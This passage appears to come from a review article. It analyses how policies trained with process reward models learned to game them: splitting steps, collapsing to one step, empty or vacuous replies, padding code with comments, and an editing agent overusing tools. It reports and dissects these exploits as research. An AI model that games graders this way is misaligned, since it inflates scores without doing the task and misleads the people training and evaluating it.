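With the format rule in force, the step-augmented reward instead led the policy to break simple operations into smaller ones. As it did, the training reward and the average number of steps both rose steadily.

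Rahman and colleagues print two of the policy's solutions to the problem of finding the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The solution from update 80 has 19 steps, and the one from update 270 has 39. In the early solution, the policy converts 17 to b + 7 in one step. In the later one, it writes that 17 "represents a number in base b", writes that 17 needs converting, returns to it again, writes 1 × b + 7 and then simplifies. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70.

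The team says the policy splits steps because this raises the share of correct ones, but adding steps doesn't raise the share by itself. If every step is correct, a 19-step solution and a 39-step solution both earn the full 0.4. In the printed pair, the longer solution should even have earned slightly less, because it lists 14 among the divisors of 56 that are greater than 16. The shorter solution doesn't make this error, and the longer one corrects it two steps later. The policy must have learned to split steps on other problems.

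When a solution contains an error, splitting its steps raises the share that are correct. One wrong step out of 19 gives a share of 0.947, while one out of 39 gives 0.974. Smaller steps are also safer, because a remark about notation, for example, is hard to get wrong. In the selective-advantage runs, the team also observed that the PRM-CoT struggled to judge long solutions accurately and marked few of their steps as incorrect.

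Even these small gains can have a large effect on training, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Going from 18 correct steps out of 19 to 38 out of 39 adds only about 0.011 to the reward. Suppose all 16 solutions to a problem get the verdict Yes, and half have a share of 18/19 and the other half 38/39. The rewards are then 0.979 and 0.990, and the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as right and wrong solutions would get if the verdict split the group in half. Whenever the verdicts agree, the difference in shares supplies the entire training signal, which favors splitting.

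Selective advantage without an extra penalty on steps produced even greater growth. This method keeps the verdict's advantage only on steps marked correct in solutions that did better than the group's average, and on steps marked incorrect in solutions that did worse. It is meant to avoid punishing good steps in a failed solution.

Rahman and colleagues write that the PRM-CoT marked so few steps as incorrect in long solutions that most steps kept their advantages, so the selection had no effect. By their formula, steps marked correct keep their advantages only in successful solutions. In failed ones, their advantages are set to zero. If a failed solution has 39 steps and the PRM-CoT marks only one as incorrect, only that step is penalized. Long solutions are therefore fully rewarded when they succeed and barely penalized when they fail, which creates a clear incentive for the policy to write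 more.

### Shrinking to a single step

The global step-reward gives 1/n for each correct step and −1/n for each incorrect one. Without a further penalty, the policy instead learned to put its entire solution in a single step.

The bias toward single-step solutions comes from subtracting the baseline once per step, as in the early version of PURE. The training program averages the rewards of all steps in all 16 solutions, subtracts that average from each step's reward, divides by the spread, and then adds up the results from each point onward. The team instead attributes the bias to dilution, because one correct step earns 1/1 = 1.0 while several steps share the reward. But four correct steps earn 0.25 each, which also adds up to 1.0, so an entirely correct solution has the same total reward at any length.

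Take a group of only two solutions, both correct throughout:

| | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Total reward | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average over all five steps | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reward minus average, per step | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| Divided by the spread (0.3) | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Step advantage at the start | **2.0** | **−2.0** |

In general, when every step in a group is correct, the step advantage at the start of a solution is

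(1 − its number of steps ÷ the group's average number of steps) ÷ spread.

Training reinforces solutions that are shorter than average and discourages longer ones. The average falls as the policy's solutions get shorter, so the bias persists until every solution has one step. As in PURE, the bias reverses if incorrect steps outweigh correct ones, so the bias towards one step grows as the policy improves.

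PURE's policy shortened its answers in the same way under a discriminative PRM, so this failure has little to do with whether the PRM writes its judgments as text. Its cause also doesn't explain the splitting under the step-augmented reward. There the program computes one reward for the whole solution and subtracts the group's average only once, so the number of steps doesn't automatically raise or lower the result.

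### How much accuracy each exploit cost

Only the appended problems caused accuracy to collapse. The step-augmented reward produced the lowest accuracy of the four formulas, but no collapse. The team describes how solutions changed in the runs where they shrank to one step, and under selective advantage without a step penalty, but gives no accuracy figures for either. A correct solution is still correct when written as a single step, so the main loss may be the step-level feedback.

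The other three formulas worked once the team added constraints. The table gives average percentage scores on six mathematics benchmarks for policies trained on the verdict with the format rule. The second column of figures, calculated here from the team's results for each benchmark, averages over 16 sampled solutions per problem.

| Training | Greedy | Average of 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting model) | 34.5 | 34.6 |
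| Verifiable reward | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| PRM verdict | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| PRM-CoT verdict | 47.4 | 45.2 |

The PRM-CoT policy beat the one trained on known answers by 3.5 points with greedy decoding and by slightly more with sampling, so luck on a few problems is unlikely to explain the gap. The policy trained with the PRM without explanations did no better than the one trained on known answers, even though that PRM had scored higher on ProcessBench than the PRM-CoT. Because some Qwen models improve even with meaningless rewards, the team also trained a policy with coin-flip rewards, and its accuracy stayed flat.

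These results support written explanations more than step-level rewards, since the policy that scored 47.4% never received a step score. The comparison with the verifiable reward is also uneven, because the PRM-CoT is twice the policy's size and was trained on a 32B model's checks. Some of the 32B model's knowledge could therefore have reached the policy through the PRM-CoT's verdicts.

The team compared all four formulas by their average score on MATH-500 and two years of AIME. Selective advantage scored 44.0%, the global step-reward 41.19% and the verdict alone 41.13%. This is some evidence that step judgments can help, but the two AIME sets make up two-thirds of the average and have only 60 problems between them. The selective advantage score presumably also depends on "step penalties" that the paper mentions but doesn't define, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

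### Training the verifier alongside the policy

The global step-reward came from *RL Tango*, which reported no collapse in runs of 200 to 300 updates. The MIT team divided the reward by the number of steps to remove any bias towards a particular length. One of the paper's printed mathematics solutions has 17 steps, so the policy had not shrunk every answer to one step.

Two differences probably matter most. The policy in *RL Tango* also received a verifiable reward on every problem, and in the GRPO runs the weight on the step advantage started at only 0.1 and decayed to 0.001, whereas Rahman and colleagues kept it at 0.2. In the two-solution example above, the short and long solutions differ in step advantage by 4.0, which contributes 0.8 to the combined advantage at a weight of 0.2 but 0.004 at 0.001. The MIT team chose the decay "to reduce reward hacking risks", so its stable runs are weak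 evidence about whether generative PRMs resist hacking when their step scores keep a substantial weight.

The 7B verifier trained alongside the policy, with one update for every three policy updates. It earned a reward when its final verdict matched the known correctness of the answer, and no one labeled individual steps. Early on, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the verifier learned to answer "incorrect" every time. The team fixed this by giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions.

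One printed check shows how written judgments can be useful. The policy's solution gives 1,000 as the number of integers for which an expression with logarithms is real, but the correct number is 901. The verifier marks the last seven of the 17 steps as incorrect and identifies sign errors in two intervals. It correctly rejects the solution, although its own count, 899, is also wrong. But ten correct marks and seven incorrect ones give this failed solution a positive step total of 3/17, which the verifiable reward has to outweigh.

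With GRPO, adding the verifier raised the average over five mathematics benchmarks from 37.0% to 46.1%, and the gains with two other algorithms were similar. Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. The policy trained on the verifiable reward alone reached 74.6% on MATH-500. Cheng and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues started with the same Qwen model but prepared it differently, and their corresponding runs reached 79.4% and 83.7%, respectively.

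The MIT team also froze the verifier in a smaller experiment, in which 1.5B models had to join the last letters of the words in a list. The policy's accuracy stayed flat for the first 20 updates because the step judgments were inaccurate. Accuracy improved as the weight on those judgments decayed, but it never caught up with the baseline. The inaccurate judgments therefore slowed learning even though known answers were available and there was no sign of an exploit.

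*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used language models to grade whole answers in medicine and science against lists of criteria, found that a stronger grader can delay a policy's decline. On an outside medical benchmark, a policy trained with a weak grader peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With a stronger grader, the policy was still improving at the end of the run, although a panel of reference models rejected some of the criteria it was newly credited with meeting. A generally strong grader may still miss a trick that was absent from its training data. The PRMs of Rahman and colleagues were twice the size of the policy and scored well on ProcessBench, but within 100 updates they were giving full marks to the matrix problem.

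## Models trained on step scores alone in 2026

When a run rewards correct answers or a required format as well as PRM scores, it is hard to tell how much the PRM contributed to the result. In 2026, two teams trained policies on PRM scores alone and used known answers only to measure accuracy. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) published their runs in *Reward Under Attack* in March, and Gadetsky and colleagues published theirs in May. Both teams saw policies stop solving problems, as PURE's policy did when it began to reply "Thank you."

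### A small policy and two PRMs

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, once with each of two PRMs. Skywork's 1.5B PRM estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so they used the last step's score as the reward for the whole solution. Alibaba's Qwen team built its 7B PRM to find the first error, so Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. Neither rule adds up step scores, so padding a solution with extra steps could not raise the reward the way it had for Gao and colleagues' policy.

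| | Skywork PRM (1.5B) | Qwen PRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | last step score | lowest step score |
| Course of the reward | from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | 1.0 within 100 updates |
| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | near zero, with a peak of 3–4% | fell to 0% |
| What the policy wrote | elaborate but flawed solutions | one opening sentence |

With Qwen's PRM, the policy came to answer every problem with the same words: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

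That sentence contains no mathematics, so it has no mathematical error. Because it is the only step, its score is also the minimum. The policy could almost never solve an AIME problem, so nearly all its real attempts included a wrong step that could lower the minimum. Suppose seven of eight replies are real attempts with a lowest step score of 0.05, and the eighth stops after a harmless opening that scores 1.0. GRPO then gives the short reply an advantage of about 2.6 and each real attempt about −0.4.

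The policy trained on Skywork's PRM did not do this. The choice between using the last score and the lowest score can't fully explain the difference, because the two are the same for a one-step reply. A more likely reason is that a PRM that predicts success estimates a low chance of it after one line of work on a very hard problem, so the policy had to write something that looked like a solution progressing toward an answer. Using the last score probably made this easier, since a mistake in the middle lowers the reward only if it also lowers the PRM's final estimate.

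Tiwari and colleagues call the two outcomes "performative complexity" and "vacuous safety". In their abstract, they report PRM rewards above 0.9, which fits the run with Qwen's PRM better than the one with Skywork's.

### The rewording test

The policy trained on Skywork's PRM might have been reasoning better without yet reaching correct answers. To check, the team gave it problems from AIME 2025, which it had not trained on. They then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics and had the PRM rescore them. If the higher reward came from better reasoning, rewording should not have changed the scores.

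| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean PRM reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording the solutions lowered it to 0.472, a loss of 0.169. By this measure, 43% of the gain (0.169 ÷ 0.395) depended on how the policy phrased its solutions.

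The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, and Tiwari and colleagues call it the content component. It isn't necessarily an improvement in reasoning, because rewording doesn't change the order of the steps, the choice of method or the final answer, and the PRM may overrate any of these. Accuracy stayed close to zero throughout training, so there is little sign that this part of the gain came from better mathematics.

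The 43% would be too high if rewording lowered a solution's score regardless of who wrote it. *Reward Under Attack* reports, in its summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, that rewording a correct solution barely changes its score, which makes such an effect less likely. But that check used Skywork's 7B PRM, not the 1.5B one, and the comparison above has no figure for reworded solutions from the untrained policy.

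The policy's learned behavior partly carried over to new problems. The reward rose by about 0.7 on the training problems and by 0.395 on AIME 2025.

### Stagnation on very hard problems

An AIME set has only 30 problems, so the peak accuracy of 3–4% corresponds to about one problem. In the run with Skywork's PRM, accuracy started near zero and stayed there while the reward rose. Reward and accuracy diverged, but the run can't show a collapse because the policy had almost no accuracy to lose. The ICML summary of *Reward Under Attack* describes a model "scoring nearly perfectly while getting the math right less than 4% of the time", which a reader could easily take to mean that training ruined a capable model.

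The run with Qwen's PRM is more convincing because the collapse is visible in the output. A policy that writes only an opening sentence would fail on easy problems too.

It is also unclear whether any reward could have taught this policy much from these problems. A verifiable reward gives GRPO no learning signal when every solution in a group is wrong, and the team did not report a comparison run with such a reward. They also did not report the batch size, the length of the runs or the number of repetitions.

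Skywork's PRM was used on problems where it is weak. Skywork's model card reports tests in which the PRM picked the best of 64 solutions to each problem. The solutions came from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the PRM ranked them by their average step score, not the last one. On AIME 2024, its picks were right 10.0% to 16.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% to 16.7% for majority voting. On the easier MATH problems, the PRM beat majority voting with all three models, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. If a PRM can hardly pick out correct solutions to a set of problems, it is a poor reward for training on them.

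Training without known answers can also collapse when no PRM is involved. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that reward a policy for agreeing with the majority of its own sampled answers. Accuracy often rose early and then fell sharply, as the policy converged on the same final answer for whole batches of problems. So if a run that uses a PRM without known answers collapses, that doesn't by itself show that the PRM was at fault.

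### The same PRM with a stronger policy

The empty opening occurs in larger policies too. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) also used Qwen's 7B PRM, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its step scores alone. The model's responses grew shorter until they were meaningless short strings.

Ding and colleagues explain this differently. In their method, each token's advantage is the score of its own segment minus an average. If a solution opens with weak segments and improves later, training makes the opening less probable, and the good part becomes less probable with it, because the policy can only reach it through the opening. They expect a collapse when

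a × t > b

where t is the number of tokens in the opening, a is how far those tokens fall below the average, and b is how far one later token rises above it.

Nearly every long solution with a below-average start would meet this condition, so it does little to predict which runs will collapse. A 100-token opening that falls short by only 0.1 per token gives 10 on the left, while b can't exceed 1 for a PRM that scores between 0 and 1. The condition also compares a whole opening with a single later token, although a good later segment has many. It doesn't fit the AIME run with Qwen's PRM, where all the tokens in a solution shared one reward and the policy still ended up writing almost nothing. A PRM that scores harmless text highly is a simpler explanation for both runs.

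Training on a judge's score alone can improve accuracy for longer before it collapses. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B with a language model's rating of the whole solution, which could be 0, 0.5 or 1. They call the judge a rubric-based PRM, but it gives no step scores and needed no step labels. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 32.8% to 44.0% by update 300. Then the solutions grew much longer, and accuracy fell to 29.6% by about update 600 and to 2.4% within another 100 updates. When the team sampled three solutions to a hard number theory problem from a later version of the model, all three began with real work and then switched to the same unrelated exercise about vectors. The policies in *SPARK* had learned to append problems in much the same way.

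### A PRM trained without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, asked whether a PRM could be trained without step labels or known answers. They took the solutions in PRM800K, discarded the human labels and used a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to judge where the first error in each solution was most likely to be.

To test the idea that the first error is at step j, they write a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after step j. They then look at the probabilities that the model gives those signs:

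score(j) = log p(+ after step 1) + … + log p(+ after step j − 1) + log p(− after step j)

If there is no error, every step gets a plus sign. Take a solution with three steps, and suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after them. Multiplying the probabilities is equivalent to adding their logarithms:

| First error | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
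| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | **0.50** |
| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.22 |

The error is most plausibly in step 3. The team scored about 13 solutions together so that the model could use already marked solutions as examples. This improved its judgments, but it also allowed the score to become very high when every solution in the batch had the same verdict, such as "no error". To counter this, the team penalized batches in which more than about three-quarters of the verdicts were "error in the first step" or "no error". Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train a PRM, built on the same 14B model, to choose the error positions that scored best.

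For comparison, they also trained a PRM from the same 14B model on the same solutions, using the human labels. When each PRM picked the best of eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, average accuracy over three benchmarks was 60.1% for the label-free PRM and 60.0% for the human-labelled one, so this comparison alone gave no reason to prefer either.

The label-free PRM isn't unusually good at finding errors. Its F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench average about 48, compared with 57.5 for PURE's PRM.

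### When reward hacking began

The team trained the same three policies as PURE, using PURE's code, minimum rule and batch size. They ran each combination of policy and reward three times, planning 532 updates per run. The table shows the average reported accuracy, in percent, across MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

| Policy | Verifiable reward | Human-labelled PRM alone | Label-free PRM alone |
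|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | no result; hacking from about update 30 | 48.6; hacking from about update 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | no result; hacking before update 50 | 54.3; no hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8; hacking after several hundred updates | 47.3; no hacking |

Two results are missing because the team saved each policy every 50 updates, and the 7B policies trained with the human-labelled PRM began reward hacking too early to leave a usable version. Where hacking began later, the team evaluated the last version saved before it. The 48.6 for Qwen2.5-7B is therefore the score of a version from early in training, not the final one.

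The start of hacking was easy to see without known answers, because the PRM reward jumped, the responses became much shorter, and the policy moved sharply away from the starting model. A team training on unlabelled problems could use these signs to stop a run and go back to an earlier version, if it had saved one before the hacking began.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the label-free PRM also led to less drift and longer responses than the human-labelled one. The difference in drift is consistent with what the policies wrote. A policy that writes an ordinary first sentence and then stops differs from the starting model only in stopping so early, while one that gives an empty reply differs from the first token.

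The drift penalty was far too weak to prevent either. With β at 0.001, stopping at a point where the starting model would stop once in a million times reduces the reward by about 0.014 points. The policy could gain more than that by avoiding one slightly doubtful step.

A training run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the human-labelled process reward model failed earlier when a tenth of the problems had a verifiable reward than when none did.

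### Empty replies and unfinished openings

The policies trained on the human-labelled PRM ended up producing empty replies or a few blank characters, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Since that score is modest, the real solutions they replaced must often have had at least one step that scored lower. At around update 300, one Qwen2.5-7B policy switched to continuing the instructions in the prompt, with lines such as "If you need to use variables or special functions, define them clearly".

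With the label-free PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a sensible first step and then stopped. One problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. At update 150, the policy correctly replied that there are two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and left it there. The values are 5 and 2, so the answer, 7, was a line or two away. The PRM gave the reply 0.99. At update 500, the policy had to solve

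(c − 23)/2 = (2c + 5)/7

and replied that it would start by cross-multiplying, then copied out the equation. This earned 0.98, although the answer is 57 and the reply makes no progress towards it.

Gadetsky and colleagues describe this kind of hacking as milder because the single step is correct and relevant. The text is more sensible, but none of the printed replies reaches an answer, so they are no more accurate than blank ones. The team also groups these replies with the one-step answers that Cheng and colleagues had seen, but those at least attempted the whole problem. The replies are more like the opening sentence that Qwen's PRM rewarded in the AIME run, because in both cases the policy avoids the steps where it might make a mistake. The prompt included an instruction to box the final answer, but the PRM reward did not enforce it.

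### Changing the labels

The human-labelled PRM learned by imitating labels and the label-free one by reinforcement learning, so the two differed in training method as well as in labels. To find out which difference mattered, Gadetsky and colleagues used the label-free PRM to label PRM800K, trained a third PRM to imitate those labels, and then used the third PRM as the reward for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Labels | How the PRM learned | What Qwen2.5-7B wrote after hacking began |
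|---|---|---|
| human | imitating labels | empty or very short replies |
| none | reinforcement learning | one correct opening step, no answer |
| from the label-free PRM | imitating labels | a whole solution in one long step |

The empty replies disappeared. In the printed example, the policy has to find the largest whole number n for which 1/3 + n/7 is less than 1. It works out that n must be below 14/3, checks that 4 gives 19/21 and 5 gives 22/21, and boxes the correct answer, 4. It writes all of this in a single paragraph, without the blank lines that would have divided it into steps.

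The PRM could give only one score to the entire solution, as with PURE's one-step answers. The team gives no accuracy for the run, so it is hard to say whether this did any harm. The policy may have solved as many problems as before while making the step scores useless.

The team concludes that the type of hacking comes mainly from the labels, not from how the PRM learned. This is well supported for the empty replies, at least on this one policy. Both PRMs that learned by imitation started from the same model and the same solutions, and only the one with human labels led to empty replies. But how the PRM learned seems to have mattered too. Training a new PRM on the label-free PRM's judgments changed the outcome from an opening without an answer to a complete solution. The team counts both outcomes as one-step hacking, even though only the second solves the problem.

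Why the human labels led to empty replies is still unclear. Cheng and colleagues had blamed PRMs that process text from left to right and can't detect that a reply is about to end, but this describes all three PRMs here. A lack of empty replies in the training data can't be the full explanation either, because all three learned from the same solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues suspect that the human-labelled PRM overfitted to patterns in its labels. For example, if people seldom marked the first step of a solution as wrong, a PRM could learn to score any first step highly, even a blank one.

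## The same divergence in code generation and agent tasks

Most of the runs described so far trained policies to write solutions to mathematics problems. Three other studies trained policies to write programs, play a text game and edit film trailers. These tasks offer checks on a policy that a written solution does not, because a computer can run a program against tests, and a game or an editing workspace responds to every action. The policies still learned to raise their step scores without doing the task better.

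### Extra lines and comments in code

In October 2024, the month Gao and colleagues reported padding in mathematics, *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) described a similar problem in programs. The team, from ByteDance and Oregon State University, used PPO to train a small in-house ByteDance model on data that included about 30,000 programming problems with unit tests, which run a program on set inputs and check its outputs. A program earned 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, so the team added a PRM to give some credit to programs that nearly worked.

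For this PRM, a step is a line of the response. The labels came from completions sampled from each line tested, as in Math-Shepherd, but with up to 20 completions per line and unit tests in place of known answers. A line got +1 if at least one completion passed all the tests, and −1 otherwise. The team found the first bad line by binary search, testing the middle line first and then the middle of whichever half had to contain the error. A 16-line program takes at most five checks.

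The PRM learned to predict these labels using programs from four stages of an earlier run without a PRM. Its training data therefore included output from a policy in training, but not from one trained against the PRM's scores.

Summing the PRM's raw scores rewarded extra lines, as it had in mathematics. Dai and colleagues therefore averaged the scores across lines, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. They wrote that this would stop needlessly long responses from receiving more reward, but the policy then filled its programs with comments. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so under the labelling rule a comment counts as correct wherever the code above it can still be completed successfully.

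Suppose a program has ten lines of code with an average score of 0.2. Adding 30 comments that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.725. Gao and colleagues had padded solutions by hand and shown that averaging can reward filler. Here, a policy learned to exploit this in training.

The second repair was to give comments a neutral label of 0. If the PRM learns this label perfectly, the 30 comments in the example lower the average from 0.2 to 0.05. But comments still help a program whose average is negative, because the zeros dilute the bad scores. The same 30 comments would raise the average of a ten-line program from −0.5 to −0.125.

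The weights in the final recipe keep this loophole small. The team multiplied the PRM's reward by 0.25 when a program failed the tests and by 0.025 when it passed. The comments in the last example therefore gain about 0.09, compared with 1 for passing. After averaging, a failing program can earn at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975, leaving aside the drift penalty. If the team had summed the line scores instead of averaging them, a failing program with five lines scoring 0.9 each would have earned 1.125, slightly more than the 1.1125 for a passing program with the same scores, and the gap would have grown with each additional line at that score.

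Dai and colleagues don't make it entirely clear how much of this they saw in training. They write of the extra lines that they "observed that this can be exploited", but then describe what the policy "may" do, which could be partly a warning rather than a report. They are more definite about the comments, which they "empirically observed" even after dividing by length. They print no exploited program and give no line counts, training curves or timing for either problem. Their account is good evidence that the policy learned to write needless comments, but it doesn't show that the policy passed fewer tests as a result.

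With both repairs in place, the line scores raised the pass rate slightly, from 28.2% to 28.9% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, and from 31.8% to 32.3% on ByteDance's own benchmark. The pass rates rose further, to 29.8% and 35.8%, when the team also used the PRM as the starting point for PPO's return-predicting network. Using the PRM only as that starting point brought no benefit.

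The PRM's training data mattered more than the line scores did. With a PRM trained on all 838,000 labelled responses, the policy scored 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, below the baseline without a PRM, but it beat that baseline on the in-house benchmark. The best results came from a PRM trained on 352,000 responses that failed the tests but had a beginning the policy could complete successfully.

### An agent in a text game

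*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, February 2025) contains a clearer record of a divergence. The policy played ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. Each game has a goal, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The policy types commands such as "go to shelf 1", reads what happens, and has to find the objects it needs within 30 commands.

In each turn, the policy writes its reasoning and then a command, and the PRM gives the turn one score between 0 and 1. Choudhury trained the PRM on records of games the policy had played. The target for a command at a given point is the average result of the recorded games in which the policy gave that command at that point, with a discount for success that comes later. If three of ten such games succeeded, the target is about 0.3 before the discount. The policy and the PRM both started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

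The training method was online DPO (direct preference optimization). From a point in a recorded game, the current policy generated two responses and the PRM ranked them. The update made the higher-ranked response more probable relative to the other, with a penalty for drifting from the previous version of the policy. Because the PRM compared single responses, the policy couldn't increase its reward by taking more turns, so the sum rule doesn't explain what went wrong.

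In the run that diverged, the PRM had learned from 10,000 recorded games. The policy's success rate peaked at 82%, then fell to 70% after about 400 updates, while its PRM score on validation data kept rising. The test sets had 134 to 139 games, so the drop was about 16 games. The policy still did better than the starting model in the main experiments, which succeeded in 64.9% of games, so the damage was much milder than in most of the mathematics runs. Choudhury does not describe the responses that earned the higher scores, so the policy may have been writing more persuasive reasoning, choosing commands that only looked sensible, or doing something else.

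Choudhury considers two possible causes of such hacking. The policy may drift too far from the attempts the PRM was trained on, or the PRM may have been trained on too few attempts. The experiment was meant to control for drift and test the second cause by comparing PRMs trained on 10,000 and 70,000 attempts, or about three and 21 for each of the 3,257 training games. With three attempts per game, many targets must be based on a single result, so a sensible command gets a low target if the policy later failed for an unrelated reason.

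The published results don't show whether the larger dataset helped. For the PRM trained on 70,000 games, the paper plots the success rate but not the PRM's score, so readers can't check whether the two diverged. The plot comes from a comparison between training the PRM to predict success directly and training it to predict which of two actions is better. The two methods did about equally well. The paper reports a success rate of 73.9% for training with 70,000 games, but elsewhere gives the same figure for 10,000. Either way, it is below the 82% that the diverging run reached before its decline.

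### Several reward models with the same blind spot

Choudhury also tried to detect the problem without measuring success, which can take a lot of resources when an agent has to act in a real environment. The method was to train several reward models on different parts of the data. Growing disagreement among them about the policy's responses could be a sign that the policy had moved beyond what they could score reliably. This didn't work because all of their scores rose during training.

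A likely reason is that the models made similar mistakes. Splitting the data gives each model different games, but if they all start from the same language model and learn from the same policy's games, they may have the same gaps. They can then all overrate the same response. An ensemble like this can reveal errors caused by how the data happened to be split, but not errors that every part of the data encourages. Models with different origins might have disagreed sooner, though the paper doesn't test this.

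Retraining the PRM was more useful. In the main experiments, Choudhury repeated a cycle three times in which the latest policy played new games, the PRM learned from them, and the policy trained against the updated PRM. The success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8%, and finally 88.1%. It levelled off within each cycle, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the PRM, and rose again after the PRM was updated. DeepSeek had objected weeks earlier to the resources such retraining requires, but it requires fewer with a 3-billion-parameter model in a simulated household.

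Another run with only 10,000 games was unstable from the start. The policy began at about 64%, dropped to 32% and then recovered. Choudhury attributes the instability to noise in the PRM. The drop can't be counted as reward hacking without a curve of the PRM's scores, and the recovery makes a lasting exploit unlikely.

To steady the training, Choudhury changed the PRM's targets to

(1 − α) × original target + α × advantage under a reference policy

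where the reference policy is an existing agent that succeeds in 65% of games, and the advantage measures how much an action improves on what that agent would be expected to achieve. With α at 0.5, the success rate rose steadily to 82% over 700 updates. However, the estimate of the reference policy's prospects came from 70,000 of its games, so the improvement may owe as much to the extra data as to the formula.

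### An editing agent that kept gathering evidence

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (October 2026), Zhao, Cao and Hu reported a divergence in a much longer task, editing film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, which can read images as well as text, on 716 tasks made from 43 films and their released trailers, and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films.

The tasks cover four stages of video editing. In Content Selection, the agent chooses the clips for a short section of a trailer, and in Narrative Sequencing it puts clips in order. In Rough Cut, it decides where each clip starts and ends. In Fine Cut, it adds dialogue, music and transitions to a fixed sequence of pictures and renders the result. The agent has tools for viewing frames, analyzing sound and checking its files, and it can take up to 100 turns.

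A finished edit receives an outcome reward between 0 and 1. In the first two stages, this is a verifiable reward, computed by a formula that compares the agent's choice with the released trailer. Rough Cut combines a formula with ratings from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Fine Cut uses only that model's ratings.

The process reward came from a smaller Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which followed written instructions to rate each turn −1, 0 or +1. Zhao and colleagues averaged three ratings per turn. They call the judge a PRM, but they report only prompting it, not training it on step labels. Their study is therefore less direct evidence about learned PRMs than the other two. It can show what happens when a policy trains on turn-by-turn ratings, but not what a network trained on step labels would overrate.

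The team used GRPO, with 16 tasks and eight attempts at each in every update. For each turn, the advantage was

outcome advantage + λ × process advantage

where the process advantage compares a turn's rating with those for the same turn number in the other attempts, divided by their spread. In the run with a fixed weight, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

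By the end of training, the agent overused its tools. On the test tasks, it averaged 166 tool calls and 144 images viewed per attempt, compared with 52 and 84 for an agent trained on the outcome reward alone. In 44.1% of its attempts, it kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns or context, compared with 0.3% for the other agent. An attempt that doesn't deliver the required files scores zero, even if the agent studied the clips carefully.

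The extra work was most obvious on the shorter tasks. On the first three stages, the agent took about 32 to 38 turns when trained on the outcome reward alone, and 70 to 85 when trained with the fixed process weight. On Fine Cut, the agent took about 85 turns, but the untrained model had already taken 87.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the process reward first encouraged useful habits, such as looking at the clips, and later made the agent overuse them. One possible cause is the judge's instructions, which give a turn +1 for finding relevant new information or for an edit that clearly advances the task, but 0 for routine file operations and honest status updates. The message that ends an attempt may well count as a status update and so earn 0.

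Suppose that at some turn, seven of the eight attempts inspect a new clip and earn +1, while the eighth finishes and earns 0. The process advantage of finishing is then about −2.5, or −1.24 after multiplying by 0.5. If half the attempts eventually succeed with a score of 1 and the rest score 0, the outcome advantage of a success is only 0.94, so training would make the finishing message less probable even if that attempt succeeded.

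The rule against repetition was too narrow to prevent this. The agent received −1 for repetition only if it ran the same shell command three turns in a row, got the same text back each time, and was clearly doing redundant work. Looking at a slightly different part of a clip would not trigger the penalty.

In this account, the agent can fail even when the judge scores every step correctly, because each inspection may reveal something new and deserve its +1 without the agent ever delivering an edit. The mathematics policies mostly exploited text that a PRM had overrated, such as "Thank you." or an empty heading. A more accurate PRM would have helped there, but it would not help an agent that takes too many individually worthwhile steps.

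### Reducing the process weight to zero

Zhao and colleagues also ran a version in which the process reward guided only the early part of training. It started from the fixed-weight run's policy at update 20, so the two versions shared their first 20 updates. Between updates 20 and 30, the weight at update u was

λ = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³

and from update 30 onward it was zero. The cube makes the weight fall quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. *RL Tango* had also reduced the weight on its step scores, though never to zero.

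The table compares the final policies on the test tasks. Scores are averages over four attempts at each task.

| Training | Content Selection | Fine Cut | All tasks | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
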